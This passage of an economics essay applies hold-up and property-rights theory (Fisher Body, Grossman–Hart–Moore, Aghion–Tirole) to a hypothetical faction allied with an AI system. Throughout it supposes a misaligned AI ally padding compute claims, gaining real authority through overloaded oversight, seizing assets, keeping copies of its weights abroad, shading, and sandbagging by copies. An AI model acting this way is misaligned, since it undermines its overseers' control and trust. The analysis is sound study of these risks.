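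Freeland does find a hold-up, but eight years after the merger. The brothers had received about $68 million in the 1926 sale, mostly in GM stock, and had used the stock as collateral for other investments. The Depression wiped out their fortune. In 1933 they asked for options to buy 200,000 GM shares at $40, the market price, and in March 1934 they announced that they would all leave unless they got something. Sloan conceded options on 100,000 shares. Lawyers advised that neither GM nor du Pont, GM's largest shareholder, could legally grant them, so senior executives of both companies offered options on their own shares. According to a letter from the time, most of the executives at the meeting thought the demand "was almost a 'hold up'".

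The threat was serious because GM's managers still knew little about making bodies. The brothers had deliberately kept their division separate, and Sloan had allowed it because he hoped independence would make them loyal. GM owned all of Fisher's plants by then, but it feared the brothers would join a competitor and take staff with them. Afterwards, GM made the two eldest retire, spread the options over three years to keep the other four, and took over running the division.

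Klein doubts that this was a hold-up. He values the options at about $1.1 million, which is small beside the tens of millions the brothers had received in 1926. No contract obliged them to stay. Their pay had depended on GM stock that they no longer held, so GM may have needed to give them a new reason to work hard. Klein also argues that if the brothers held GM up in 1934 by using its dependence on them without breaking a contract, then what Fisher did in 1925 was a hold-up too. Freeland's best answer is that Fisher had ordinary business reasons to stay in Detroit, whereas the brothers openly used their threat to leave to demand money.

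Scholars no longer seriously dispute the main events. The contract tied GM to Fisher, the plants built before 1925 were mostly where GM wanted them, Fisher resisted the move to Flint, and the brothers threatened to leave in 1934. Scholars still disagree about motives and money. Nobody has shown conclusively whether Fisher forced GM to pay for plants in 1922 or accepted a normal arrangement, or how much the profit from the formula influenced its decision to stay in Detroit. The most direct evidence that GM felt exploited is Sloan's testimony, which he gave more than 25 years after the events.

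### Terms that protect one side can arm it

Suppose an AI ally spends a year learning a faction's railways and fears that the faction will then replace it. To reassure the ally, the faction promises to use no other system for military planning for ten years. It also promises whatever computing time each task requires, plus a tenth for the ally's own purposes. These promises protect the ally's investment, but they have the same flaw as Fisher's formula. A plan that takes 1,000 chip-hours gives the ally 100 for itself, and one that takes 3,000 gives it 300. If the faction suspects padding, it can't ask another system for a comparison without breaking its promise.

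The incentive follows from the terms under any reading of the Fisher case, but whether a partner would act on it depends on which of the disputed readings is right. If Coase is right, Fisher had such an opportunity for years and did not use it. Coase expected restraint because Fisher had other customers, a reputation to protect and brothers in senior posts at GM. An AI ally would have no other customers, and nobody knows whether it would care about its reputation. So even if Coase is right about the Fishers, their good behaviour should give a faction little comfort.

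A related lesson about timing rests almost entirely on Klein. He calls the conditions under which neither partner would gain from a hold-up the contract's "self-enforcing range", and he thinks an unexpected change, such as the surge in demand for closed cars, can push the partners outside it. If so, an ally's good behaviour during the war is weak evidence of how it will treat the faction after victory. Klein's own example fits the theory imperfectly, because the surge also made GM's future business more valuable to Fisher, so Fisher had more to lose from a hold-up. He tentatively suggests that Fisher's leverage grew even faster, since by 1925 a shortage of bodies threatened the whole of GM. If he is right, the faction should worry most about an ally whose withdrawal would stop several ministries at once.

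### Buying the assets without the skill

After 1926 GM owned Fisher's plants, machines and contracts, but it still depended on six Fisher brothers. A faction that seizes a data centre and nationalises the developer could be in a similar position. It would have a stronger claim to its AI ally's skill than GM had to the Fishers', because the skill is in the weights, which it can copy. It would still need engineers who know how to run and repair the system, and they could resign, as the brothers threatened to. It would also need the ally to do its best. GM's executives worried that the brothers might stay but lose interest in their work, and a faction might find it hard to detect the same change in an AI.

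This lesson depends only slightly on Freeland's reading. Klein disputes his use of the word "hold-up" and argues that the merger strengthened GM's position, but he does not deny that the brothers threatened to leave or that GM's executives gave way. Klein himself pointed out in 1988 that a company cannot own its employees' skill, but he thought a merger would still help because the skill was spread across a large team whose members could hardly all agree to leave together. That safeguard may be missing with an AI ally, because copies with the same dispositions might all refuse without having to persuade one another.

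Hart gives a different reason for expecting the merger to protect GM. People who need particular machines to use their skill have little bargaining power against whoever owns the machines. The 1934 episode is evidence that this did not apply to the Fishers, since GM believed they could work for its competitors. The argument applies better to an AI, because a model cannot do anything without compute.

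GM also caused part of its own trouble. Sloan left the division alone for eight years, and GM's managers never learned its work. A faction would repeat the mistake if it let its ally run the supply system without a group of its own officers who understood how it worked.

### One famous case

Economists made Fisher Body famous because it seemed to illustrate a theory, so its fame is not independent evidence that the theory is true. The accusation has also changed, from misplaced plants and wasteful labour, to a single plant in Flint, to who paid for new plants in 1922. Klein may simply have learned more from the archives, but the case is still a poor test of the theory, because the conclusion stayed the same after the original evidence was dropped.

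By contrast, A. O. Smith of Milwaukee made car frames with equipment that was largely specific to GM, its main customer, and Coase found that the two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging. He took this as a sign that long contracts usually work. Klein's argument that partners take precautions against hold-up has better support than Fisher Body. Many studies of other industries have found that companies are more likely to merge with a supplier when their investments are specific to each other. These studies do not measure how often a partner with the power to hold another up does so. A faction would most like to know that frequency, but there are no cases of AI allies from which to estimate it.

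### Where the comparison fails

GM and Fisher could both go to court. Fisher's position was strong in 1925 because a judge would have enforced the ten-year contract against GM. The courts also limited what Fisher could do, and Klein doubts that they would have let it build a plant in Alaska and bill GM for the freight. An agreement between a faction and an AI ally may have no judge whom both sides accept. Each side's power would then depend on what it could do without a court, so a badly drafted clause would be less dangerous than it was for GM, and a well-drafted one would be less useful.

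GM owned most of Fisher Body before 1926, and it combined the two companies' interests by making the Fisher brothers GM shareholders. The brothers wanted money, which GM could provide. A faction cannot easily offer its ally a share in the state, and a misaligned ally may want something the faction would not give on any terms, such as freedom from human control.

The Fisher Body dispute also took place in peacetime. Chevrolet lost sales when bodies ran short, but no enemy was waiting to exploit the shortage. The two companies' common purpose of selling cars did not end on a particular day either. Their crisis came because their joint business was growing, whereas after a victory the faction may need its ally less in some areas and more in others. GM could also have waited until 1929, when the contract would have ended and it could have started making its own bodies or looked for another supplier.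 A faction whose air defence depends on its ally may have no such date to wait for.

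## Residual control rights in the Grossman–Hart–Moore model

When General Motors bought Fisher Body, it gained the right to give orders about the plants but still depended on the Fisher brothers. Klein and Williamson explain why two separate companies may fight over a gap in their contract. They explain less well why a purchase should end the fight, since the supplier's former owner becomes an employee with his own interests. Grossman and Hart (1986) raised this objection and a second one in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. Suppose a company buys its supplier, keeps the old owner on as manager, pays the subsidiary the old contract price and lets the manager keep the subsidiary's profit. Both would be at least as well off as before, and the company could still step in whenever that helped. By this reasoning, purchases would never do harm and nothing would limit the size of companies.

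Grossman and Hart argue that a purchase transfers residual control rights from one party to the other, and that the party that loses them then has less reason to invest. Hart later developed this argument with the economist John Moore.

### Specific and residual rights

Grossman and Hart divide contractual rights into two types. Specific rights are those the contract names, such as a publisher's right to a certain number of copies of a book, and residual rights are all the others. Because a full list of rights would cost too much to write, one party may prefer to buy every right except the few that the contract names. They define ownership as the purchase of these residual rights. In their example, if the publisher learns that a second print run would be profitable but the contract does not provide for one, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print more copies.

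Ownership in this sense concerns control rather than income, since a company can pay a salary or a piece rate regardless of who owns the machines. Job titles also matter little. Some American insurance companies sell through their own employees and others through independent agents, and Grossman and Hart think the important difference is who owns the list of policyholders. An agent who owns the list can take his clients to another company. Grossman and Hart exclude from the owner's rights any that a government or someone else has taken by force, an exception that matters much more in wartime.

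This definition also shows why a purchase can do harm. A purchase would be harmless if the new owner could commit to interfering only when that helped both sides. But nobody can write that promise into an enforceable contract, because residual rights are the ones that the parties could not specify in advance. The manager knows this and puts less effort into improvements that the owner could later exploit.

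A wartime agreement might give the AI ally a specific right to a tenth of a data centre's running time but leave open who may fill the building with newer chips. If the faction owns the data centre, it makes that decision. The faction can assure the ally that it will never use this power against it, but the ally has no more reason to believe the assurance than the manager had.

### Two dates

Grossman and Hart's model has two firms, each run by a manager who receives all of his firm's benefit. At date 0 the managers sign a contract, and soon afterwards each makes an investment specific to the relationship. At date 1 they decide how to use the assets and receive the benefits. In the alliance, date 0 falls during the war and date 1 after the victory.

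Their example is a power station next to a coal mine. The station installs a boiler that works badly with impure coal, and nobody can list in advance every impurity that might matter. Later the problem turns out to be ash. If the station owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig where the coal has little ash, and if the mine owns the station, it can order the engineers to adapt the boiler to the coal.

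The managers cannot contract at date 0 on the later decisions, because there are too many possible circumstances to describe. They also cannot contract on the investments, which may consist of effort that no court could measure, or on the benefits, which are private and do not appear in the accounts. If they could contract on even one of the three, they would get the best possible result under any ownership, so ownership would not matter. Grossman and Hart admit that ruling out all three completely is a very strong assumption. In their model, the contract can only assign the assets and set a payment.

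By date 1 the uncertainty is gone. Both managers know the same facts, only a few decisions matter, and the managers can write a new contract at no cost. They therefore always agree on the decisions that give the largest joint benefit, whoever owns the assets. Ownership determines what would happen if they failed to agree, because each owner would then use his assets in his own interest. Grossman and Hart assume that the managers split the gain from agreeing equally.

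Let q° stand for the decisions the owners would take without an agreement, and q* for the decisions that maximise the joint benefit. Let B₁(a₁, q) be the first party's benefit after it has paid for its investment a₁, and B₂(a₂, q) the second party's. The first party ends up with

U₁ = B₁(a₁, q°) + ½ [B₁(a₁, q*) + B₂(a₂, q*) − B₁(a₁, q°) − B₂(a₂, q°)]

The first term is its fallback and the bracket is the total gain from agreement. At date 0 it chooses the investment that makes U₁ as large as possible, which is the one where

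½ ∂B₁(a₁, q°)/∂a₁ + ½ ∂B₁(a₁, q*)/∂a₁ = 0

Each derivative measures how much a little more investment adds to the first party's benefit, after subtracting the cost of that investment. The first derivative applies if the talks fail and the second if they succeed. The talks always succeed, so the best investment for the pair satisfies ∂B₁(a₁, q*)/∂a₁ = 0. But the first party still gives half the weight to the first derivative, because a better fallback gets it a larger share.

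In this model, ownership affects investment only through q°. A new owner would choose a different q° if the talks failed, which changes the parties' fallback payoffs and therefore their investments. The decisions at date 1 are still the best ones for whatever investments the parties have made.

Grossman and Hart then compare sole ownership by either party with separate ownership. They assume that extra investment brings a larger return when a party's total benefit is high. A sole owner then invests too much, because without an agreement it would run everything for its own benefit, which would raise the return on its investment. The other party invests too little. Separate owners usually both invest a moderate amount. Sole ownership is therefore best when one party's investment matters far more than the other's, and separate ownership is best when both matter. If the later decisions hardly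 affect one of the parties, the other should control them.

Grossman and Hart tested the idea on the insurance business. An agent who works hard to keep clients is rewarded when they renew, but the company can ruin those renewals by raising prices or cutting service. The model therefore predicts that agents will own the client list where renewals depend on their effort. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums for property and casualty insurance, where clients renew often, and about 12% for life insurance, where clients seldom switch. The pattern fits the prediction, but it comes from one industry, and the economist Howard Marvel had already attributed part of it to whether the agent or the company does the advertising.

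### Ownership as the power to exclude

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the model to any number of people and assets, and reduced ownership to a single right, to exclude others from using the asset. An employer who owns a workshop can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer who dislikes one worker in an independent workshop can only stop dealing with the whole business, including its machines. People who need an asset for their work act partly in its owner's interest, because they will have to bargain with that owner later.

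In their main example, a chef can spend 100 learning a particular cuisine for a luxury yacht. The skill is useless on other boats. It is worth 240 to one tycoon who entertains on board, and nothing to anyone else. A skipper sails the yacht, but the others could easily replace him. The chef ought to learn the cuisine, since the skill costs 100 and is worth 240.

If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the tycoon's money and the skipper's permission to use the galley. Hart and Moore assume that the three would share the 240 equally, which leaves the chef with 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with him, gets 120, and learns the cuisine. The chef would also learn it if he owned the yacht himself.

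Hart and Moore also give the skipper an investment. He can spend 100 studying the history of the islands to plan better cruises, which adds another 240 for the tycoon. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would share with both the others and expect only 80. If the tycoon owns it, the chef and the skipper each expect 120, and both invest. The tycoon is the best owner although he invests nothing, because the others' work is worthless without him. Hart and Moore's general rule is that a party who is indispensable to an asset should own it. The others need that party's agreement anyway, and if someone else owned the asset, they would have to share the gains with that owner too.

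Hart and Moore derive their result on complementary assets by dividing the yacht into a galley and a hull, each useless without the other. Other customers can now use the yacht, and the chef, the skipper and the tycoon can each make an investment worth 240. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each needs the other's consent and expects 120 from his own investment, while the tycoon needs both and expects 80 from his. If the chef owns both parts, he keeps the full 240 from his investment. The skipper still gets 120, and the tycoon's share rises to 120 because he now bargains with one person. Nobody has less reason to invest than before, so assets that are useless apart should have a single owner, though the rule does not determine who that owner should be.

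In the general model, each person receives their Shapley value, which is the average of what they add to a group over every order in which the group could form. Hart and Moore use this to show that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset, and that someone who is replaceable and invests nothing should have no control. They allow an exception for investments in the asset itself rather than in people's skills. If two people build something to sell and only one of them owns it, the other has no reason to build, so joint ownership may be better. An AI model that a faction and its ally improve together may be closer to this exception than to the yacht example.

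These results depend on the assumption that people invest too little. Hart and Moore note that where people would invest too much, hold-up can be useful, and it may be right to separate complementary assets or keep them from an indispensable partner. A faction might well think that a misaligned ally was investing too much if it used its spare computing time to learn how to run every ministry. Their framework can cover this case, but their main results do not.

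### The faction's investment and the ally's

Neither paper concerns AI, and the following numbers are invented. During the war, the faction can retrain its tax and customs officers to work through the ally. This costs 60 and will add 100 to what the two sides can produce after victory. The ally can prepare a plan for demobilising the army and reopening the ports. The plan costs it 50, in computing time it would otherwise use for its own purposes, and adds 80. Neither investment decides the war, so fear of hold-up could prevent both. Together they would create 180 at a cost of 110, for a joint gain of 70.

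For now, this section treats the weights, compute and data as a single block of assets. If the faction controls them and the talks after victory fail, its officers can still get 60 of the 100 from the systems they know. Getting the remaining 40 requires the ally's cooperation, and the two sides split it equally, so the faction receives 80 and its investment is worthwhile. The ally has no fallback because it cannot use its plan without the data centre. It would receive half of 80, which is less than the plan costs, so it does not prepare the plan.

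If the ally controls the assets, it can get 40 of its own 80 without the faction, and the faction's fallback is zero. If each side can block the other, neither has any fallback.

| Control of the assets | Faction receives (cost 60) | AI ally receives (cost 50) | Who invests | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faction | 60 + 20 = 80 | 0 + 40 = 40 | Faction | 40 |
| AI ally | 0 + 50 = 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 | AI ally | 30 |
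| Each can block the other | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 40 = 40 | Neither | 0 |

Mutual vetoes are the worst arrangement here, though they might seem the fairest between partners who distrust each other. A third owner does not help either. If an easily replaceable cloud operator owned the data centre, it would be in the skipper's position, and a three-way split would leave the faction with about 33 from its investment.

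In the model, however, control rights matter only through their effect on investment. A faction might be willing to give up a gain of 40 for a veto that could stop its ally from seizing power. Grossman, Hart and Moore had no reason to consider a partner that might use the assets to remove the other side.

In this example, the ally should also prefer the faction to control the assets. The faction then gains 20 after costs, and the ally gains 20 without investing anything. When the ally has control, the faction still gains 20 but the ally gains only 10. In practice, the ally would probably want control anyway, because a data centre is useful for much more than tax collection and demobilisation.

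Two arrangements would reach the full 70. One is to divide the assets, which would work if the officers' work and the ally's plan depended on different ones. Each side would then control what it needed, the faction would receive 80 and the ally 60, and both would invest. Hart and Moore similarly find that unrelated assets should have separate owners. But the weights, compute and data are more like the hull and the galley, since a model cannot run without chips. Splitting complementary assets can produce the mutual vetoes in the bottom row.

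The other way is to leave control to chance, which Hart and Moore allow in their general model. Suppose both sides invest first and then draw lots, with a 40% chance that the faction gets the assets. The faction expects 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62 from its investment, and the ally expects 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52. Each return exceeds that side's cost. Any chance for the faction between one third and one half would work. No government would let a draw decide who controls its data centres, but uncertainty during the war about who will end up with them could have the same effect if both sides put the odds in that range and do not mind the risk.

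The example relies most on the assumption that the faction has a fallback of 60 when it controls the assets. Grossman and Hart assume that an owner can easily find subordinates to carry out its decisions, so none of them can hold out for better terms. They mention an exception in which a client buys a law firm with a single lawyer and is no better able to demand a special service than before. Hart makes the same point about a coal mine with an irreplaceable manager. If nobody can get anything from the systems without the AI ally's willing work, the faction receives 50 whether or not it controls the assets, and it does not invest. Control by the faction then yields nothing, while control by the ally still yields 30, so in the model the ally should control the assets. The result therefore depends largely on whether the faction can copy and run the weights without the ally's agreement.

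The assumption of costless renegotiation is also doubtful for an alliance. Hart describes a model of debt in which a mine manager owes 80 but has only 40. The mine will earn 100 next year if she keeps it, and a lender who seized it could sell it for 60. Both would gain if the lender waited for a share of the 100, but he seizes the mine now because he knows the manager could keep all of it next year. An ally that can offer only future work has the same problem. If the faction cannot hold it to its promise, the faction might switch it off even though both would prefer a deal. Grossman and Hart acknowledge that when something obstructs renegotiation, control affects how much there is to share as well as who gets it.

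### Maskin and Tirole's criticism

The managers in these models cannot describe the future well enough to write a full contract, but they can work out what each investment will earn them. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that these two assumptions conflict, because people who can foresee their possible payoffs can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

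In a simple case, a buyer will need one particular good but cannot yet say which. The contract can have the seller describe a good when the time comes and let the buyer either accept it and pay its full value or refuse it and pay nothing. The seller then earns money only by offering the right good, and the two can divide the gain with an advance payment. A faction could use the same kind of contract to buy from its ally a service that neither can yet describe.

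Facts that both sides know but cannot prove to a court are harder to deal with. Hart explains the solution with the coal mine. For example, the mine's cost might be 10 while the manager claims that it is 16. The power station knows the true cost and has the right to challenge her. If it does, she pays a large fine to a third party and then gets an offer of 13 for the coal, halfway between the two figures. If her cost were really 16, she would lose 3 by accepting, so accepting proves that she lied, and the power station collects the fine. If she refuses, the power station has to pay the fine. The station therefore challenges only lies, and the manager, foreseeing this, tells the truth. The contract can then tie her payment to her cost and give her the same incentive to reduce it as owning the mine would.

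Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, parties who cannot describe future circumstances can achieve as much as if they could. The parties must either be able to commit not to renegotiate or be at least slightly averse to risk. A court must also be able to tell whether a proposed action is feasible.

Details that affect nobody's payoff must also not reveal how hard someone worked. In one of their counterexamples, a worker who tries produces a blue widget and one who shirks produces a red one. A contract that mentioned colour could reward effort reliably, but no later procedure can make the parties reveal the colour, because neither cares about it. This exception might matter for an AI ally, because if neglected work left some harmless pattern in its records, the faction could use the pattern as evidence only if someone had thought of it when drafting the agreement.

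Maskin and Tirole accept that the costs of writing contracts matter in reality, but object that the models leave so much out without justification. Tirole (1999) describes the same tension between assuming rational parties and assuming costly contracts. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, calls the literature's ideas about ownership valuable and objects only to some of their foundations.

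Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), which the journal printed directly after Maskin and Tirole's paper. According to Hart, their defence works if both parties are indifferent to risk, no third party can collect fines, and the parties can always renegotiate at the end. He later wrote that he was not very comfortable with these assumptions. He puts more weight on the fact that, in the eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he had not seen a single contract that used such a mechanism. He did not think that slow-witted judges could be the whole explanation, and concluded that the parties are not fully rational.

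That conclusion is a poor defence of the model in the case of an AI ally, which might follow a procedure of challenges and fines more easily than a mine manager could. But the procedure also requires someone outside the alliance to hold the fines, and the two sides must be unable to reopen the agreement. These conditions are hard to meet where no court has power over either side. Both sides must also know the truth, and the faction often cannot check its ally's claims, whereas the power station knew what the coal cost. Maskin and Tirole's criticism is therefore weaker against the alliance than against the commercial contracts they had in mind. The lack of a court is also a problem for the idea of ownership, because an owner then has only the rights it can defend.

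### Grievances

In 2008 Hart and Moore offered a different theory, summarised in Hart's Nobel lecture, that does not rely on investment. They suggest that a contract shapes what each party feels entitled to, and that a party that feels short-changed responds by "shading", which means doing less than its best while staying within the terms.

In Hart's example, a buyer values a widget at 20. The seller's cost will probably be 10 but may be 16, and both parties will learn which, although a court will not. A flexible contract lets the buyer choose a price between 10 and 16 once the cost is known, so trade always takes place. But if the cost is 10 and the buyer pays 10, the seller feels cheated of the extra 6 he could have received. He then shades, meaning he performs less well, which reduces the buyer's payoff by some fraction of that 6. A fixed price of 10 causes no resentment but prevents trade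 when the cost is 16.

If the fraction is one half and the high cost has a 20% chance, the flexible contract gives the buyer 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4 on average, while the fixed price gives 0.8 × 10 = 8. The buyer chooses the fixed price and gives up a worthwhile trade one time in five. The flexible contract is better for the buyer if the chance of a high cost exceeds three in seven. Maskin and Tirole's criticism does not apply to this theory, because a procedure that gives one side all the gains would cause resentment, and nobody can write a contract against shading.

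Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested the idea on students who played buyers and sellers. Shading cost the seller a little and the buyer a lot. Sellers shaded a good deal under flexible contracts and rarely under fixed-price ones, and buyers often chose the fixed price and earned more with it. If sellers were fully rational, they would never have shaded, and buyers should always have chosen the flexible contract.

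Ownership still matters in this version, because it affects how much there is to divide and so what each side thinks it deserves. If the faction keeps every data centre after the victory and gives its ally the smallest allowance the wartime agreement permits, the ally could respond with slightly worse forecasts without breaking any promise. That would look much like the shirking the faction already finds hard to detect. Nobody knows whether an AI would act out of grievance. The experiments tested people and used small stakes.

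The faction may be the party more likely to feel cheated. In Hart and Moore's theory, a contract seems fair because the parties agreed on it in a competitive market, before they depended on each other. Hart cites some evidence that people also accept terms as fair without competition. But a faction that was losing the war, and had only one capable AI to turn to, might later feel that it made its promises only because it needed rescue, and feel little obligation to do more than they strictly require.

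## Who controls weights, compute and data

The invented figures for the tax officers and the demobilisation plan are based on one party controlling all the weights, compute and data. In practice several parties hold them, with different kinds of claim. Legal title is the recognised right to decide an asset's use. Effective control is the practical ability to use the asset or to shut others out. In peacetime the two usually go together, because police and courts back the owner. An army that occupies a data centre has effective control without title. An engineer who resigns but still knows the administrator password also has some control without title.

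### What an AI system can own

An AI ally cannot hold title to weights, compute or data. Only a legal person can own property, and the law gives that status to human beings and to bodies such as companies and states. No country appears to have extended it to an AI system. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special status for advanced robots as "electronic persons", but the European Union never created one. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a person. The best-known court cases arose when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system as the inventor. An American appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023. Those rulings interpret patent statutes and do not decide who may own property, but nothing in them supports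 ownership by an AI.

A wartime clause that gave the ally a data centre would therefore give it no right that a court would recognise. A company or a trustee could hold the data centre and promise to run it as the ally wished, but the ally could not sue if either broke that promise. The faction could change the law so that its ally could own property, but a later government could change it back.

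Any power the ally has over the assets must then come from effective control, which requires no one's consent. AI agents accessed computer systems without authorisation several times in 2026.

### Deciding without the right to decide

An ally can also gain control with the faction's full approval, by knowing more than the people who supervise it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, and either may fail to learn what the projects are worth. If the superior learns this, she picks the project that suits her best. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be much worse for her.

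Let E be the probability that the superior finds out and e the probability that the subordinate does. Her preferred project is worth B to her, and his favourite gives her a fraction α of that on average. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, she expects

EB + (1 − E)eαB

and the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose that before the war the faction's staff could properly check 80% of the plans that reached them, and that the ally understands 90% of them. The ally would effectively decide 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of the time. If the war leaves the staff time to check only 20%, the ally decides 72% of the time, although its formal rights are exactly what they were. If α is 0.75, the faction's expected gain falls from about 0.94B to 0.74B.

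Overload and urgency both shift real authority to the subordinate, and both are common in war. Aghion and Tirole add that authority also shifts when several superiors must all agree before anyone can intervene, because they then intervene less. If a faction required its army, treasury and justice ministry to agree unanimously before overruling the ally, perhaps as a safeguard against rash decisions, it would strengthen the ally.

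The superior in the model knows α, which measures how close the subordinate's aims are to hers, and she approves proposals because the aims are close enough. A faction can only guess how far a misaligned ally's aims diverge from its own, and it might keep approving plans that a better-informed staff would reject. The superior can also reverse any decision she dislikes, but the faction may have nobody left on its staff who knows how to run the railways another way.

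### Weights

The developer normally claims the weights, but the law supports that claim less than it supports a factory owner's claim to a machine. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) reviews US law. Copyright protects expression but not systems or methods, and the Supreme Court decided in 1879 that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping method gave no exclusive right to the method. McCabe treats weights as unprotected by copyright because they are numbers that make a system work, and nobody reads them as expression. Patents suit discrete inventions and fit badly with something that changes gradually through training. Trade secret law may cover weights if they are valuable because they are secret and the developer takes reasonable steps to keep them so, but it does not stop a competitor from discovering the same thing independently.

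McCabe is a lawyer who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts, and his essay gives his own reading of law that the courts have not settled. If he is right, a developer's control over its weights depends mostly on keeping the files to itself and on contracts with the people who use them.

Whoever has the weight files and any key needed to decrypt them has effective control of the model. Copying the files costs almost nothing, and the original holder can still use the model afterwards. But it loses the power to exclude others, which is how Hart and Moore define ownership. The holder of one copy can exclude others from that copy only. If the faction seizes the weights but the developer has a backup abroad, the faction can run the model indefinitely but cannot stop the developer from selling it to a neighbouring state. The faction also cannot be sure that no other copy exists, since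 an engineer may have kept one or the ally may have sent one out. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can exclude others from using the model.

A second copy of the ally running abroad adds little to what the ally can demand for its plan for the faction's ports, because that plan is worth nothing to another country. The copy matters more for the ally's general position, because the faction can no longer end the ally's existence by deleting its own files.

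### What a model learns from its customer

A model's weights change only when engineers train it further, which is called fine-tuning when the new material is small and specialised. This can produce either a complete new set of weights or a small add-on file that adjusts the original weights and is useless without them. An add-on and the original weights are like the galley and the hull of Hart and Moore's yacht. If the faction holds the add-on and the developer holds the original, each can stop the other from using the adjusted model, and Hart and Moore's reasoning favours one party owning both.

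Property law does not say who should control these assets, so contracts usually decide. In the AI supply contracts McCabe describes, the supplier sells access to a service, so the customer never acquires the system. The customer owns only the text or images that the system returns, and the supplier keeps every right the contract does not expressly grant. Since the contract does not mention updated weights, they stay with the supplier. Another clause usually gives the supplier all improvements, whoever contributed to them, and a third forbids customers to use the output to train a competing system. The supplier thus gets residual control rights through the wording of the contract, without buying an asset.

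McCabe gives the hypothetical example of a bank that licenses a fraud-detection system. The system improves greatly as the supplier trains it on the bank's transactions and its staff's corrections. The contract gives the supplier all "derivatives and improvements", and when the contract ends, the supplier sells the improved system to the bank's competitors. McCabe says these terms follow a pattern he has seen in financial services contracts. Under similar terms, a faction might spend two years training a model on its convoy movements and then learn that the developer had sold the improved model to a neighbour.

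A customer who leaves also has to start over with a model that knows nothing about it. McCabe counts this as a switching cost, in addition to moving files and retraining staff. In hold-up terms, part of the customer's relationship-specific investment ends up in a file that its partner owns. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same process from the worker's side as the "Codifier's Curse". When experts use a system to solve problems, the system captures their solutions, and their know-how becomes capital that its owner can keep from them. For example, a quartermaster becomes slightly easier to replace each time he corrects the ally's estimate of how long a bridge repair takes.

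McCabe argues that courts should hesitate before enforcing such clauses, because they recreate a monopoly that copyright law deliberately withheld. He would not strike down all such contracts, and American precedent is divided. In 1988 one appeals court refused to enforce restrictions that amounted to copyright in a program's functions, but in 1996 another enforced a contract restricting the use of a database that copyright did not cover. McCabe also finds that large companies negotiate price and service levels but rarely get these clauses changed. Governments have more leverage, and American officials have sought to use it through a clause for federal AI licences. A government at war could take the updated weights if it knew where they were.

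### A skill that someone else can hold

The theory of ownership assumes that machines can be transferred but skills cannot. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, working paper 1991, journal article 1994) applies this assumption to lending. An entrepreneur borrows money for a project that needs his skill, and he can walk away at any time. If he does, the lender gets only the equipment, since no court will force him to work.

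In one example, a project earns 10 in each period, and the equipment is worthless without the borrower. He can promise the lender 8 of the first period's 10, because the lender can seize the takings if he does not pay. He cannot credibly promise another 8 for the next period, because when it begins he can threaten to quit, and the lender would settle for 5. For this reason, some worthwhile projects never get a loan.

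Now suppose, going beyond Hart and Moore's model, that the lender who seizes the equipment also receives a copy of the entrepreneur's skill, and that the copy earns 9 without him. The entrepreneur's threat to quit would put only 1 at risk, so he could keep at most 1. He would be a much safer borrower, but he would have much less reason to acquire the skill.

An AI ally is in this second position. *The Turing Trap* (2022) notes that a person's knowledge is inalienable in practice, because nobody can know everything another person knows, and in law, because nobody can transfer ownership of it. Once knowledge is digital, others can own it, move it and concentrate it. The ally's skill has been digital from the start, and the party it is negotiating with may hold its weights.

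The ally's demobilisation plan costs it 50 and adds 80. With the faction in control of the assets, the ally received 40, half of the 80, because the faction could get nothing from the plan alone. Suppose instead that the faction can run a copy of the weights and draw 60 of the 80 without the ally's cooperation. Only the remaining 20 depends on an agreement, so the ally receives 10 and the faction 70. In general, if the faction can draw s alone, the ally receives ½(80 − s).

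If the plan cost 50, the ally would not have prepared it in either case. If it cost 30, the ally would have prepared it for a return of 40 but not for a return of 10. With control of the assets the ally would still receive 60, so lacking control now costs it 50 instead of 20. A faction that can copy its ally's skill therefore pays less for past work and gives the ally a stronger motive to take the assets for itself.

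These figures assume that a copy works willingly for the faction that runs it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) observes that a model holds something like tacit knowledge, which machines can apply but people cannot read. A faction's officers therefore cannot learn what the ally knows by reading its weights. They have to ask a copy of the ally, and the copy probably shares the ally's aims.

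The copy may then deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. If it delivers only 20 of the 80 when it could have delivered 60, the share that needs an agreement rises to 60, and the ally's part of it rises from 10 to 30. The faction can defend itself by running the copy thousands of times, retraining it, or going back to an older version. It also has a wartime record of how well the ally planned when both sides wanted to win. An ally that moved 40 trains a night under bombardment will have trouble explaining why its copy can manage only 15 in peacetime. The record is less useful for tasks the ally never did in the war, such as setting tax rates.

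### Local knowledge and the centre

Officers can lose their skill in the same way the ally can. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies the ownership model to a headquarters and two local managers, such as café managers in a chain. Each manager knows the neighbourhood's tastes, and the café is worthless without that knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that such knowledge cannot be passed on to a central planner. As long as that holds, the managers should own the cafés in this model, because ownership gives them more reason to learn what their customers like. AI weakens Hayek's premise because it can turn sales records and the habits of skilled staff into databases and weights that headquarters can own.

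Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is better if

λ > 1 + 3α

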